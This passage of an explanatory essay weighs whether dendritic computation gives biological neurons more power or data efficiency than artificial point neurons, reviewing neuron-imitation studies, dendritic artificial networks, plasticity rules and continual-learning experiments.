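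| B and D | 1 | 1 | No |

Three point neurons can solve it too. One adds A and B and fires if the sum reaches 2, another does the same with C and D, and a third fires when it receives a signal from either of them. This is the same arithmetic as in the table. The neuron with dendrites uses one cell instead of three, but it needs just as many weights.

It also needs the right synapses on the right branches. If A and C shared a branch, the cell would fire for the wrong pairs. Learning can produce a suitable arrangement, at least in a model neuron. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026), a model neuron with nonlinear dendrites learned a task in which the only clue was which groups of inputs tended to vary together. A version with a single compartment did little better than chance.

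Some human neurons may have another way to do this. Shapira and colleagues describe a calcium spike in the upper dendrites of human cells that is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and smaller when the input is stronger. A dendrite like this can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which is called exclusive or (XOR). A point neuron could do the same if its function f rose and then fell. In the example above, weights of 0, 3, 1 and 2 for A, B, C and D give totals of 3 for both of the right pairs and 1 and 5 for the wrong ones, so a unit that fires only near 3 would get all four cases right. The proof therefore applies only to point neurons with the usual functions, which keep rising or level off.

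### Imitating a whole cell

The example has four inputs, but a real neuron has thousands. The Hebrew University study mentioned earlier, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021), measured the complexity of a whole cell by how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. The researchers took a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, sent it streams of spikes, and recorded its voltage and firing at every millisecond. They then trained artificial networks to predict this output from the same inputs.

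*A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the size of the five-to-eight-layer network at roughly 600 to 900 point neurons, which Quanta Magazine rounded to about 1,000. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors, which fits the account of local spikes above.

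The figure of 1,000 depends heavily on the kind of network used to imitate the neuron. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the 2021 network, with its roughly 10 million parameters, was poorly suited to the task. It had no memory, so it had to reprocess a long stretch of past input at each millisecond. They built a model with a few slowly fading memory units, a little like the charge that lingers in a cell's membrane. It met the same standard of accuracy with about 8,000 parameters, and the smallest successful version had 5,329.

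The simulated cell had 1,278 inputs, so a point neuron with the same inputs would have 1,279 parameters (one weight per input, plus a threshold). By parameter count, the cell is four to six times as complex as a point neuron. But parameter count doesn't measure how much arithmetic a model does, and the smallest models have to update every millisecond. These models added up the inputs on each branch, then combined the branches nonlinearly, much as in the 2003 formula. Without the nonlinear step, they imitated the cell much less accurately.

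### Complexity that may not be useful

Even a perfect measurement of how hard a neuron is to imitate would not show how much useful work it does. Soon after the 2021 study appeared, St Jules (2021) suggested in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* that people might be underestimating animal brains by up to a thousand times. One of several objections in the comments compared neurons to the transistors in a computer chip. A first approximation to a transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, but the chip uses it only as an on-off switch. Someone who judged the chip by how hard its transistors are to imitate would greatly overestimate what it computes.

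The same commenter pointed out that the artificial network imitated a simplified simulation of a neuron. Real cells do things that the simulation leaves out, such as storing information by changing which genes are active. So the measurement could underestimate what it takes to imitate a whole cell and still greatly overestimate what it takes to imitate the part that matters to thinking.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised two other problems. The study did not test how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Each kind of system can be inefficient at imitating the other, so a large number in one direction is weak evidence about which is more powerful. The study also imitated only one cell. Imitating a million neurons together might take far fewer than a million times the units needed for one, because much of the detail in each cell could average out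 or not affect the result. By the end of the discussion, St Jules thought a factor of 10 was a reasonable guess, which is closer than the original 1,000 to the parameter count that Spieler and colleagues later obtained.

Moldwin and Segev came closest to the reverse test in an earlier experiment, where they trained a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell with the perceptron rule. This method was designed for point neurons and strengthens or weakens synapses after each mistake. The cell had to fire for half of a set of input patterns and stay silent for the rest. With 100 patterns, both the cell and a point neuron got every pattern right. With 2,000 patterns, the point neuron got 77% right, while the cell got 70.5% with synapses spread over the whole tree and 55.8% with all of them in the distant tuft. Guessing would give 50%. Signals from the tuft fade on the way to the cell body, and strengthening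 a synapse helps only up to a point.

The dendrites were a slight handicap on this task. But the perceptron rule changes only the strength of synapses and does not group related inputs on the same branch, so the experiment mainly shows how well a biological cell can act as a point neuron. In *What can a neuron compute* (2026), researchers trained a simulated rat cell with a method that adjusts both the strengths and the positions of its synapses. The cell classified images and sounds considerably better than a perceptron did. It also learned 10-bit parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of its ten inputs are active. Removing the dendritic nonlinearities or collapsing the dendrites made performance much worse.

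That is far more than a single point neuron can do, but a small network of point neurons can also compute parity. *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) describes a classic solution that uses six neurons for ten inputs. Five of them count the active inputs, with thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sixth doubles the number of those five that fire and subtracts the number of active inputs. With seven active inputs, four of the five fire and the result is 8 − 7 = 1, which means odd. With eight active inputs, four still fire and the result is 8 − 8 = 0, which means even. These weights are easier to write down than to find by training, so a network may need more than six neurons to learn parity easily.

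The training method used for the rat cell has a similar limitation. It sends error signals backwards through an artificial copy of the cell, and brains probably have nothing like that copy. The result shows what a neuron could compute with well-chosen synapses, but not whether neurons in a living brain ever develop them.

### Are human neurons special?

The Hebrew University group has since compared human and rat neurons, in the study behind the Xinhua report mentioned earlier. The researchers measured a neuron's complexity by how hard it is for an artificial network to imitate, as Steigman (2026) explains in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and trained networks of the same size to imitate each one.

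Their score for an imitation is the AUC. Take one random millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not: the AUC is the chance that the network rates the first as more likely to contain a spike. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. Plain accuracy would be useless here, since a cell that fires once a second is silent 99.9% of the time and a network could score 99.9% by always predicting silence. The researchers converted the AUC into a complexity index:

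index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. In the *FCI neuron TCNs* data on Hugging Face, the human cells scored between 0.31 and 0.43 and the rat cells between 0.19 and 0.25, so every human cell was harder to imitate than every rat cell. These scores correspond to an average error (1 − AUC) of about 0.006 for the human cells and 0.003 for the rat cells.

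*What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier version of the study, attributes the difference mainly to the dendrites' area and branching and to the density and nonlinearity of their NMDA receptors. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* cites an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres per cell in the upper cortical layers of humans, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents. Shapira and colleagues also report a calculation that human cells could store about ten times as much as rodent cells.

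So human neurons are probably more complex than rat neurons, but the networks' error in imitating them, though twice as large, is still very small. Networks with three layers of 128 units imitated every human cell with an AUC above 0.99. The index also comes from the same general type of network as the 2021 study, which Spieler and colleagues found wasteful. With a better-suited model, the difference between the species might be smaller or larger. Neither result would show that human neurons do something a modest group of point neurons can't.

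### Enough point neurons can do the same work

Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a network with one hidden layer of point neurons can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, over a limited range, as closely as one likes. The hidden layer may need a very large number of neurons, but the proof suggests that few, if any, tasks are impossible in principle without dendrites.

Panayiota Poirazi, who helped devise the two-layer model and has worked on dendrites since, agrees. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Smarter wiring* (2026), an interview from September, Poirazi said that enough point neurons can solve every computational problem known so far. Poirazi said the differences are "in the numbers rather than in the quality of the problem solved", but would love to see someone prove the opposite. This view carries some weight because a dendrite researcher has good reason to want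 dendrites to be indispensable.

Poirazi thinks dendrites offer efficiency instead. The brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Poirazi's models of cells in the hippocampus suggest that a neuron with clustered synapses can get the same result with fewer synapses than one whose inputs are spread evenly. They also suggest that a single cell with several clusters can respond to several different places.

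Wu and colleagues, including Poirazi, looked for similar savings in artificial networks. They replaced point neurons with units that have several nonlinear branches, and kept the total number of weights the same. For example, a layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs each has 8 × 8 = 64 weights. A layer of four neurons, each with four branches that take four inputs each, also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 weights, but it sends four signals to the next layer instead of eight.

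In tests that were mostly on image recognition, the branched networks did about as well as ordinary ones with the same number of weights, as long as they had at least a quarter as many neurons. Wu and colleagues conclude that dendrites do little to increase what a network can learn, and that earlier reports of greater capacity probably reflected sparse connections and small units, which avoid redundancy. (More elaborate trees may not help either: in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), deeper ones gave no benefit on clean images when resources were equal.)

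Sending fewer signals could still save a lot of energy. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that fetching two numbers from a chip's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. They also calculated that the length of wiring in a simplified brain network fell as the number of branches per neuron rose. Such savings would be a good reason for brains to evolve dendrites even if dendrites added nothing to what a brain can compute. The calculation left out the gathering of signals within each neuron, which is hard to separate from the computation itself, so the size of the saving in a real brain is uncertain.

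It therefore seems that a network of point neurons can be trained to do the same tasks as one with dendrites, though it may need more units or more energy. In an extreme case, that could put a task out of reach in practice. But networks with the same number of weights perform about equally well with and without dendritic branches, which suggests that point neurons need few extra parameters.

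## Do dendrites help a network learn from fewer examples?

There is little evidence that dendrites help a network learn from fewer examples. Artificial networks with dendrites have matched the performance of ordinary ones with far fewer parameters, but both kinds trained on the same amount of data. In a few cases the dendritic networks scored higher, which hints at some gain in data efficiency, but they were usually compared with weak ordinary networks. In the brain, dendrites help some neurons learn from a single event. This supports the neuron-complexity argument more directly, but simple units can implement the same learning rule.

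### Fewer parameters or fewer examples

Researchers who work on dendrites often list several benefits together. For example, the abstract of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre talk *How dendrites empower learning biological and artificial brains* lists accurate and faster learning, resistance to overfitting (learning quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones) and far fewer parameters. It does not list learning from fewer examples, and the other benefits do not guarantee it. Faster learning often means fewer passes through the same data, which saves computing time rather than examples, and a network with fewer parameters does not necessarily need fewer examples.

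A higher score from the same data is better evidence. If one network gets 60% and another gets 50% after training on the same 50,000 images, the first would probably have reached 50% with fewer images. How many fewer depends on how quickly its score rises with more data, which researchers can measure by training it on smaller sets.

Having fewer parameters can itself reduce the number of examples a network needs, because training has fewer values to determine, but only if the smaller network can still express a good solution. Among large networks, bigger ones often learn more from each example, which matters for the later question of brain size.

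Memory capacity is also easy to confuse with data efficiency. *Dendritic Computing*, by Acharya, Basu and colleagues, describes a 2001 study in which Poirazi and Mel trained simplified model neurons to sort patterns into two groups. Their learning rule replaced synapses that were active out of step with their neighbours, so related inputs gathered on the same branch. A cell with nonlinear branches learned more than 45 times as many patterns as a cell with linear branches and the same number of weights. This is a large gain in parameter efficiency, but the cell had to be trained on every pattern it learned. A learner that can memorise more patterns may need more examples to find a general rule, because more wrong rules will fit the examples it has been trained on.

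*Parameter efficient dendritic-tree neurons outperform perceptrons* (Han, Gorobets and Chen, 2022) builds on an earlier finding that one model neuron with a branching tree could match a small ordinary network of similar size at telling two kinds of image apart. Here too, the finding and the title are about what a network can do with a given number of parameters.

### Five image tests

The fullest case for dendrites in artificial networks is Chavlis and Poirazi's *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024), published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their network has two hidden layers between the image and the answer. Units in the lower layer stand for dendrites, and those in the upper layer for cell bodies. Both kinds of unit are point neurons. Each dendrite takes in 16 pixels and sends its result to only one cell body, which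 combines the results from its dendrites. The comparison network has the same number of units in each layer, but every unit connects to every pixel or unit in the layer below.

The savings come from the difference in connections. Suppose there are 2,048 dendrites and 512 cell bodies, and the image has 784 pixels. We leave out each unit's small adjustable threshold.

| Connections | Ordinary network | Dendritic network |
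|---|---|---|
| Pixels to lower layer | 784 × 2,048 = 1,605,632 | 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 |
| Lower layer to upper layer | 2,048 × 512 = 1,048,576 | 2,048 |
| Upper layer to ten answers | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Total | 2,659,328 | 39,936 |

The dendritic network has about 67 times fewer weights before either network has learned anything.

Chavlis and Poirazi tried several ways of choosing each dendrite's pixels. In one version, each dendrite took its 16 pixels at random from the whole image. In another, it took a 4-by-4 patch from anywhere in the image. A third kept the patches close together for dendrites on the same cell body. The last connected every dendrite to every pixel, which gave up most of the savings.

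They tested the networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), letters and digits (EMNIST), and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each score is the percentage of new images that the best network of each type classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Random pixels | Separate patches | Nearby patches | All pixels | Ordinary network |
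|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| KMNIST | 91.1 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| EMNIST | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 60.1 | 49.1 |

The differences are small except on CIFAR-10. On KMNIST, only the version with separate patches beat the ordinary network, by less than half a point. More impressively, versions with 16 inputs per dendrite matched the ordinary network's best results with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. They also overfitted less. Chavlis and Poirazi tried standard remedies for overfitting on the ordinary network, such as stopping training early, but these helped less than the dendritic design did.

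#### Noise and one class at a time

Chavlis and Poirazi then made the clothing test harder by adding random noise to the images. All the networks got worse as the noise increased, but the dendritic ones got worse more slowly. This result is hard to interpret because the reported scores combine each network's performance with its number of parameters and the number of passes it needed. One score multiplies the network's loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) by a factor that grows with both. If noise raised the loss of a large network and a small one by the same amount, the large network's score would still worsen more.

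Another paper, *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, reports that dendrites were a disadvantage when networks trained only on clean photographs were tested with strong noise. With the same number of connections per neuron, point neurons were substantially more accurate than neurons with 120 branches. A likely reason is that a point neuron adds up all its inputs before applying its nonlinear function, so random errors partly cancel, while a small branch has fewer inputs to average.

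In another test, Chavlis and Poirazi presented the clothing images one class at a time, and went through the classes 50 times. The network with separate patches got 59.7% right. The ordinary network got 28.5%, and its results varied a lot between runs. Training on a long series of trousers pushes a network towards labelling everything "trousers". Sparse connections probably reduce this effect, because each change affects fewer of the paths that the other classes use. This is the largest advantage in the study, but 60% is far below the 90% the same design achieved with the classes mixed together.

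### How much of the gain comes from dendrites?

None of these tests varied the amount of training data. For CIFAR-10, Chavlis and Poirazi trained every network on 45,000 images. The dendritic networks' higher scores suggest that they could have matched the ordinary network with fewer images. But a fully connected network is a poor choice for photographs, because it has to learn what an ear looks like separately for every position in the image.

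Convolutional networks, which have been standard for image recognition since the early 2010s, apply the same weights to each small patch of an image. Even a small one usually gets more than 70% on CIFAR-10, and the best image classifiers exceed 99%. So suitably arranged point neurons can learn to classify the same photographs much more accurately than any of the dendritic networks did.

Part of the dendritic networks' gain comes from the same use of patches. The version with separate patches scored 57.0%, compared with 52.5% for the version with random pixels, so patches account for more than half of the eight-point lead over the ordinary network. They can't account for all of the gain, because the version that received every pixel did best, at 60.1%. That version differed from the ordinary network mainly in that each dendrite fed only one cell body, which probably reduced overfitting by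 removing most of the connections between the hidden layers.

Other sparse networks can get a similar benefit. Chavlis and Poirazi built some with random connections and found that the difference from the dendritic networks shrank when both sampled pixels in the same way. The tree-like arrangement kept some advantage in their efficiency scores. They argue that the dendritic design is still useful because there are a vast number of possible sparse networks, and this one, taken from biology, is good. That seems like a sound reason for engineers to try it, but it also suggests that dendrites are one good wiring pattern among several.

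Dendrites look less helpful in comparisons that control for the number of weights. Wu and colleagues trained branched and ordinary networks on the same data and found that they performed almost equally well. This is evidence against a large gain in data efficiency, at least on those tasks.

*Trainable sparse dendritic networks* reports a larger-scale comparison, in which two layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were replaced with 4,096 dendritic neurons and a smaller group of inhibitory ones. The original layers have about 54 million weights, while the replacement had about 1.4 million after training. The dendritic network was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a sparse network of point neurons with about the same number of parameters. But ordinary layers did about as well as the dendritic ones when the researchers removed most of their weights and retrained them. Training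 also selected the dendritic network's connections from a much larger bank of candidates, so the network was small only after training.

### Fewer passes through the same data

Dendrites have also suggested ways to make training quicker. A larger dendritic tree has room for more synapses, but it leaks more current, so each synapse has less effect on the cell body. Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021), in *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, turned this into a rule for artificial networks:

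w = s × v ÷ n

Here v is a connection's weight before the adjustment, n is the number of inputs to the unit, and s is a number that all units share. A connection to a unit with 200 inputs therefore counts half as much as a connection with the same v to a unit with 100. Under this rule, training also changes the weights of units with many inputs in smaller steps, which keeps those units more stable.

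Bird and colleagues tested the rule on images of digits and clothing, using networks in which each unit connected to about a fifth of the pixels. After every pass through the training data, they replaced the weakest 15% of connections with random new ones. Networks with the rule consistently learned faster than those without it. In deeper networks, the rule also improved final accuracy. It did better than other common ways of rescaling weights in sparse networks.

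The network learns in fewer passes through the data, but it still uses all the same images. Its higher final accuracy might mean a small gain in data efficiency, but a network doesn't need dendrites to get it, because the rule is a single division that any point neuron can perform. The rule comes from the way dendrites leak current and doesn't require local spikes.

### The closest thing to a test of data efficiency

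Sezener, Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues (2021), in *A rapid and efficient learning rule for biological neural circuits*, claim outright that a dendritic network is more data-efficient than conventional ones. In their design, each input switches some of a neuron's branches on and others off, according to a random rule that never changes. The branches that are on add up their inputs. Every neuron in every layer learns to predict the final answer by itself, so no error signal has to travel backwards through the network. For tasks with a numerical answer, the change in each weight is:

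change = learning rate × gate × (target − output) × input

The gate is 1 if the branch is active and 0 if not. With a learning rate of 0.1, a target of 1, an output of 0.6 and an input of 0.5, a weight on an active branch rises by 0.02, while a weight on an inactive branch stays the same. For each neuron taken alone, the error has no poor local minimum where training could get stuck, which Sezener and colleagues give as a reason for quick learning.

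One of their tests used recordings from a robot arm with seven joints. From 21 numbers describing the arm's positions, speeds and accelerations, the network had to predict the turning force at each joint. With 500 branches per neuron, it was about as accurate as most existing methods and used fewer samples. With 5,000 branches per neuron, it beat almost all the other methods. In the 500-branch version, the network for each joint had 20 branched neurons, so it had roughly 20 × 500 × 21 = 210,000 weights in its branches, several times the number of training examples (about 44,000). If this was a gain in data efficiency, it came with more parameters.

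Results on other tasks were mixed. The network learned successive versions of a digit-recognition task faster than ordinary networks did. On a simulation of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, it and an ordinary network with the same number of weights both took 15 to 20 minutes to adapt to a change. Sezener and colleagues note that almost any network can learn this reflex, so the tie is weak evidence for or against a benefit from dendrites.

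The robot-arm result supports their claim better, but it compares the network with methods that differ from it in many ways, so it does not show what the branches contribute. With one branch per neuron, the network is almost the same as a Gated Linear Network, an earlier machine-learning design in which each neuron uses the input to look up a set of weights in a table. That design also learns quickly, so the branches may contribute little to the quick learning. Sezener and colleagues introduced them to make the method more biologically plausible, because a real neuron is unlikely to contain such a table.

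### Learning from a single event

Biology offers a more dramatic example of quick learning. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place, and a cell can acquire its place in one visit. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described the mechanism in 2017 and called it behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. It works roughly like this:

1. As a mouse runs along a track, different inputs to the cell become active at different places. Each active synapse probably keeps a chemical trace of its activity for a few seconds.
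2. At some point, strong input to the upper dendrites helps set off a plateau potential, a calcium spike that lasts for tens or hundreds of milliseconds.
3. The plateau strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after it. Synapses active closer to the plateau change more, and the window reaches further back than forward.
4. On the next lap, the strengthened synapses make the cell fire as the mouse approaches the same place.

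In the older textbook account of learning, a synapse strengthens when the two cells it connects fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, usually many times. A window of seconds covers much more of an animal's experience. A mouse running at 25 centimetres a second covers a metre in four seconds, so one plateau can link the cell to a stretch of track. Bittner and colleagues could also make a cell respond to a new place by triggering plateaus with an electric current, sometimes on a single lap. In brain slices, they used five pairings of input and plateau.

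In 2025 Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass based a memory model on a simplified version of this rule. Each synapse in the model is either on or off, and each new item sets off plateaus in a small random group of cells. Those cells then change the synapses that the item activates. After one presentation of an item, the network could respond to an incomplete version much as it did to the whole. It also made its responses to similar items more distinct, an effect psychologists have found in human memory. So the rule can store many items after one exposure to each, even when synapses can only be on or off.

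Dendrites take part in this learning from very little data. But Wu and Maass's model uses simple threshold units, in which a random switch replaces the plateau and individual branches do no nonlinear processing. Real neurons may need dendrites to produce the switching signal, but an engineer can supply it with a line of code.

Storing an event is also easier than working out from a few examples what will be true of new ones. A computer can save a training example after seeing it once, and a language model can use a fact from its input straight away. A place cell that has learned to fire in one corner of a box has not learned anything about boxes in general. Fast storage might still help indirectly, if the brain replays stored events and other regions learn from them slowly. That would make more use of each experience, but an artificial network can do something similar by training again on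 saved examples.

### Branches that carry error signals

Learning a general skill requires changes in many neurons, and working out how each one should change is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists three features of backpropagation that are implausible in a brain: backward connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, a global error signal, and the need to alternate between processing and learning. The paper proposes an alternative learning rule modelled on pyramidal neurons.

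Dendrites could help because a pyramidal neuron receives different information in different places. Its lower dendrites mostly get signals coming up from the senses, while its upper dendrites get feedback from higher brain regions. In one family of models, nearby inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback the neuron normally receives. If the feedback has a strength of 0.7 and the inhibition cancels 0.5, the upper dendrites are left with 0.2. That remainder is an error signal specific to this neuron, and it strengthens the synapses on the lower dendrites. A remainder of −0.2 would weaken them. The neuron can keep processing its normal input meanwhile because the two signals arrive on different branches.

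Other models use the plateau potential, including one by Galloni and colleagues described in Rutgers CABM's *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*. In this model, higher regions send down learning targets, inhibition in the dendrites controls when synapses can change, and a rule based on behavioural timescale plasticity sets the size of the change.

Experiments in mice give these models some support. In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported that synapses follow different rules in different parts of the same neuron. They watched single synapses in the motor cortex while mice learned a movement. Synapses on the upper dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, while strengthening on the lower dendrites depended on whether a synapse was active when the whole cell fired. Blocking the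 cell's firing disrupted strengthening only on the lower dendrites.

*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* tests for error signals more directly. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues chose two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and linked their activity to a display. The mouse earned a reward by changing the activity of the two groups in the required way. Because the researchers had set each neuron's role in the task, they knew which way its activity should change. In an early version of the study, they found that signals in the upper dendrites carried information about reward and error, and that the sign of these signals depended on which group the neuron belonged to. The signals also predicted how the neuron's activity would change with learning. This is good evidence that dendrites receive teaching signals tailored to individual neurons.

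Most models of how dendrites help the brain learn aim to explain how it could get roughly the same result as backpropagation, which artificial networks already calculate exactly. If dendrites solve the credit assignment problem for the brain, they may only let it learn as well as an artificial network, so it doesn't follow that the brain needs less data.

Experiments with artificial networks fit this view so far. *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (Kubo, 2026) added dendrites to a network that learns without standard backpropagation. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles into a stable state, then settles again while its output is pushed gently towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to how the activity around it differs between the two states. Kubo's version also pushes the output the other way. Each neuron had eight branches for input from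 below and two for feedback from above. On Japanese characters, dendrites raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%. A dendritic network trained with a form of backpropagation reached 91.9%.

Kubo's networks with dendrites also needed more passes through the data than those without them. Bird and colleagues found the opposite with their rescaling rule. The higher accuracy of Kubo's networks with dendrites after training on the same images may again mean a modest gain in data efficiency. But Kubo did not try smaller training sets, and the networks without dendrites differed in other ways, including their learning rates on the images of Japanese characters and clothing.

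Acharya and colleagues cite one suggestive case in which animals themselves learned faster. Mutant mice whose synapses turned over more quickly and formed more clusters on dendrites learned a fear association faster than normal mice. In a computer model, the extra turnover increased clustering and made memories overlap less. But the mutation changed more than the position of synapses, and a fear association is one of the simplest things an animal can learn.

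### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that trains matched networks with and without dendrites on several amounts of data, and no language model of any size with dendritic units. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) studies in-context learning with dendrites, but only in a single layer of neurons. One obstacle is the computing needed for realistic dendritic trees, which severely limits their use, according to *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*. Simplified branches of the kind that Chavlis and Poirazi used need much less computing, so this obstacle does not rule out a first test. *Local processors*, a review from October 2026, suggests only that sparser, more local designs inspired by dendrites may help with learning and energy efficiency.

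Researchers could use the BabyLM challenge to test whether dendrites help a network learn from fewer examples. They could train language models on 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million words, replacing the point neurons in some models with branched units. To keep the number of weights equal, they could follow *Mitigating Communication Costs in Neural Networks* (2023), an early version of the work by Wu and colleagues, and divide the number of neurons in a layer by the square root of the number of branches. A layer of 1,024 point neurons would become 512 neurons with four branches each. They would need to tune each model separately, and could train each one several times to measure how much scores vary by chance.

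The controls would matter most. A model with the same branches but no nonlinear function in them would show whether any gain comes from dendritic computation. A sparse network of point neurons would show whether the wiring alone is enough. The comparison should also include the best existing designs, such as GPT-BERT, because beating a weak model would reveal little about what point neurons can do. Researchers should also measure computation, since a model that does ten times as much arithmetic per word might learn more from each word for that reason alone.

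They could then compare how many words each model needed to reach the same score. If a dendritic model learned from 10 million words what an equally large ordinary model learned from 100 million, it would be ten times as data-efficient. How this ratio changed with more data would be just as informative as its value at any one score. Suppose a model's error is proportional to the number of words raised to the power −0.1. Halving the error then takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many words. If dendrites changed the power to −0.2, it would take only 2⁵, or 32, times as many, and the advantage would keep growing with more data. If dendrites instead reduced the number of words needed by a fixed 30%, that would be useful to engineers but would explain very little of the gap between people and frontier models.

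Everyday knowledge and in-context learning would be better tests than common grammar, because ordinary models trained on only 100 million words do badly at them. If a dendritic model developed in-context learning from that much text and a matched model without dendrites did not, this would be the strongest evidence yet that dendrites help people learn from so little data.

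## Do dendrites let the brain keep learning without forgetting?

Dendrites can reduce forgetting in an artificial network when its tasks look very different. They do this by activating different groups of neurons for different tasks, but point neurons with an added gate can do the same. Experiments on mice suggest that the brain keeps some skills separate by using different dendritic branches for them. But when tasks are similar, or each task adds new categories, replaying old examples has prevented far more forgetting than dendrites have.

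### Two tasks and one weight

Suppose a network has a single input, which is always 1, and a single weight w, so its output is w. Task A requires an output of 1 and task B an output of −1. Training on A moves w to 1. Training on B then reduces only the error on B, so it moves w to −1 and the squared error on A rises from 0 to 4.

In that example no value of w could have solved both tasks, but networks also forget when weights that solve both exist. If the network had a second input, which is 0 during task A and 1 during task B, with its own weight v, then w = 1 and v = −2 would solve both tasks. Training on A gives w = 1 and leaves v at 0. Training on B then has to lower w + v from 1 to −1, and it lowers both weights equally because both inputs are 1. This leaves w = 0 and v = −1, which is right for B and wrong for A. If something had held w still during task B, v would have gone to −2 and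 the network would have learned B without forgetting A.

The order of training can matter just as much in larger networks. In *A Study of Biologically Plausible Neural Network*, Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits across 20 tasks, turning the digits a further 8 degrees in each task. The network reached 98.2% accuracy when trained on all 20 tasks together, but only 51.9% when trained on them one after another.

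### Dendrites that respond to context

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, built the best-known network that uses dendrites against forgetting. Each neuron receives the usual inputs x and a separate list of numbers c that describes the context, such as which task is under way. The usual inputs go into a weighted sum, as in a point neuron. The context goes to several dendritic segments, each with its own weights u, and the segment that responds most strongly sets how much of the sum gets through:

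output = (w·x + b) × sigmoid(max over segments of u·c)

Here w·x is the weighted sum, b is an adjustable constant, and the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose w·x + b is 2. If the strongest segment responds with +3, the sigmoid gives 0.953 and the output is about 1.91. If the response is −3, the sigmoid gives 0.047 and the output is about 0.09. (In practice, the network worked best when it picked the response furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.)

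Each layer then keeps only the outputs of its most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. A neuron with a sum of 3 and a segment response of −3 has an output of 0.14, so it ranks below the neuron with an output of 1.91, even though its sum is larger. Training changes only the neurons that were kept and, among each neuron's segments, only the chosen one. When the context changes, the layer keeps different neurons, so the weights used for the earlier task mostly stay the same. In the toy example, this corresponds to keeping w fixed.

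#### The robot arm

Iyer and colleagues tested the network on a simulated robot arm that had to learn ten tasks, including opening a drawer, pressing a button and fitting a peg into a hole. The arm practised all ten in the same training run, so the test measured interference between tasks rather than forgetting. An ordinary network received the same information, with the task's label added to its other inputs.

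The dendritic network succeeded 87.5% of the time and the ordinary one 76.6%. The gap was largest on the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere else (47.7% against 17.3%). Results varied a lot from run to run. When Iyer and colleagues took the best of five runs for each of five starting points, the dendritic network averaged 95.6% and the ordinary one 88.2%.

The ordinary network had about 0.5 million more parameters than the dendritic one, which had 7.4 million. Another ordinary network, with 1.7 million more, did slightly worse still, at 73.1%. Iyer and colleagues conclude that in settings like this, a network with dendrites is not equivalent to a larger one without them. That is true of the networks they tested, but neither ordinary network had a gate or limited how many neurons could be active. The comparison therefore shows that extra size does little to reduce interference,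 but not whether reducing it requires dendrites.

#### Shuffled digits

The test of forgetting used handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled. Each task applied its own fixed shuffle to every image, and the network never returned to a finished task. It recognised 94.6% of new images from all the tasks it had learned after 10 tasks, and 81.4% after 100. Guessing would give 10%. When the network also had to detect task changes itself during training, it scored 94.3% after 10 tasks and 76.9% after 100.

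Iyer and colleagues then added synaptic intelligence, a method that makes a weight harder to change the more it contributed to earlier tasks. This raised the scores to 97.2% for 10 tasks and 91.6% for 100.

Dendrites alone and sparse activity alone each did better than guessing, but the combination did much better than either. Sparse activity had the larger effect. Adding dendritic segments raised accuracy slightly and steadily, while letting more neurons be active reduced it sharply. Sarfraz and colleagues report that a similar network, tested on 20 shuffles, scored 92.4% with 5% of its neurons active, 84.3% with 10%, 63.8% with 20%, and 20.8% with 50%.

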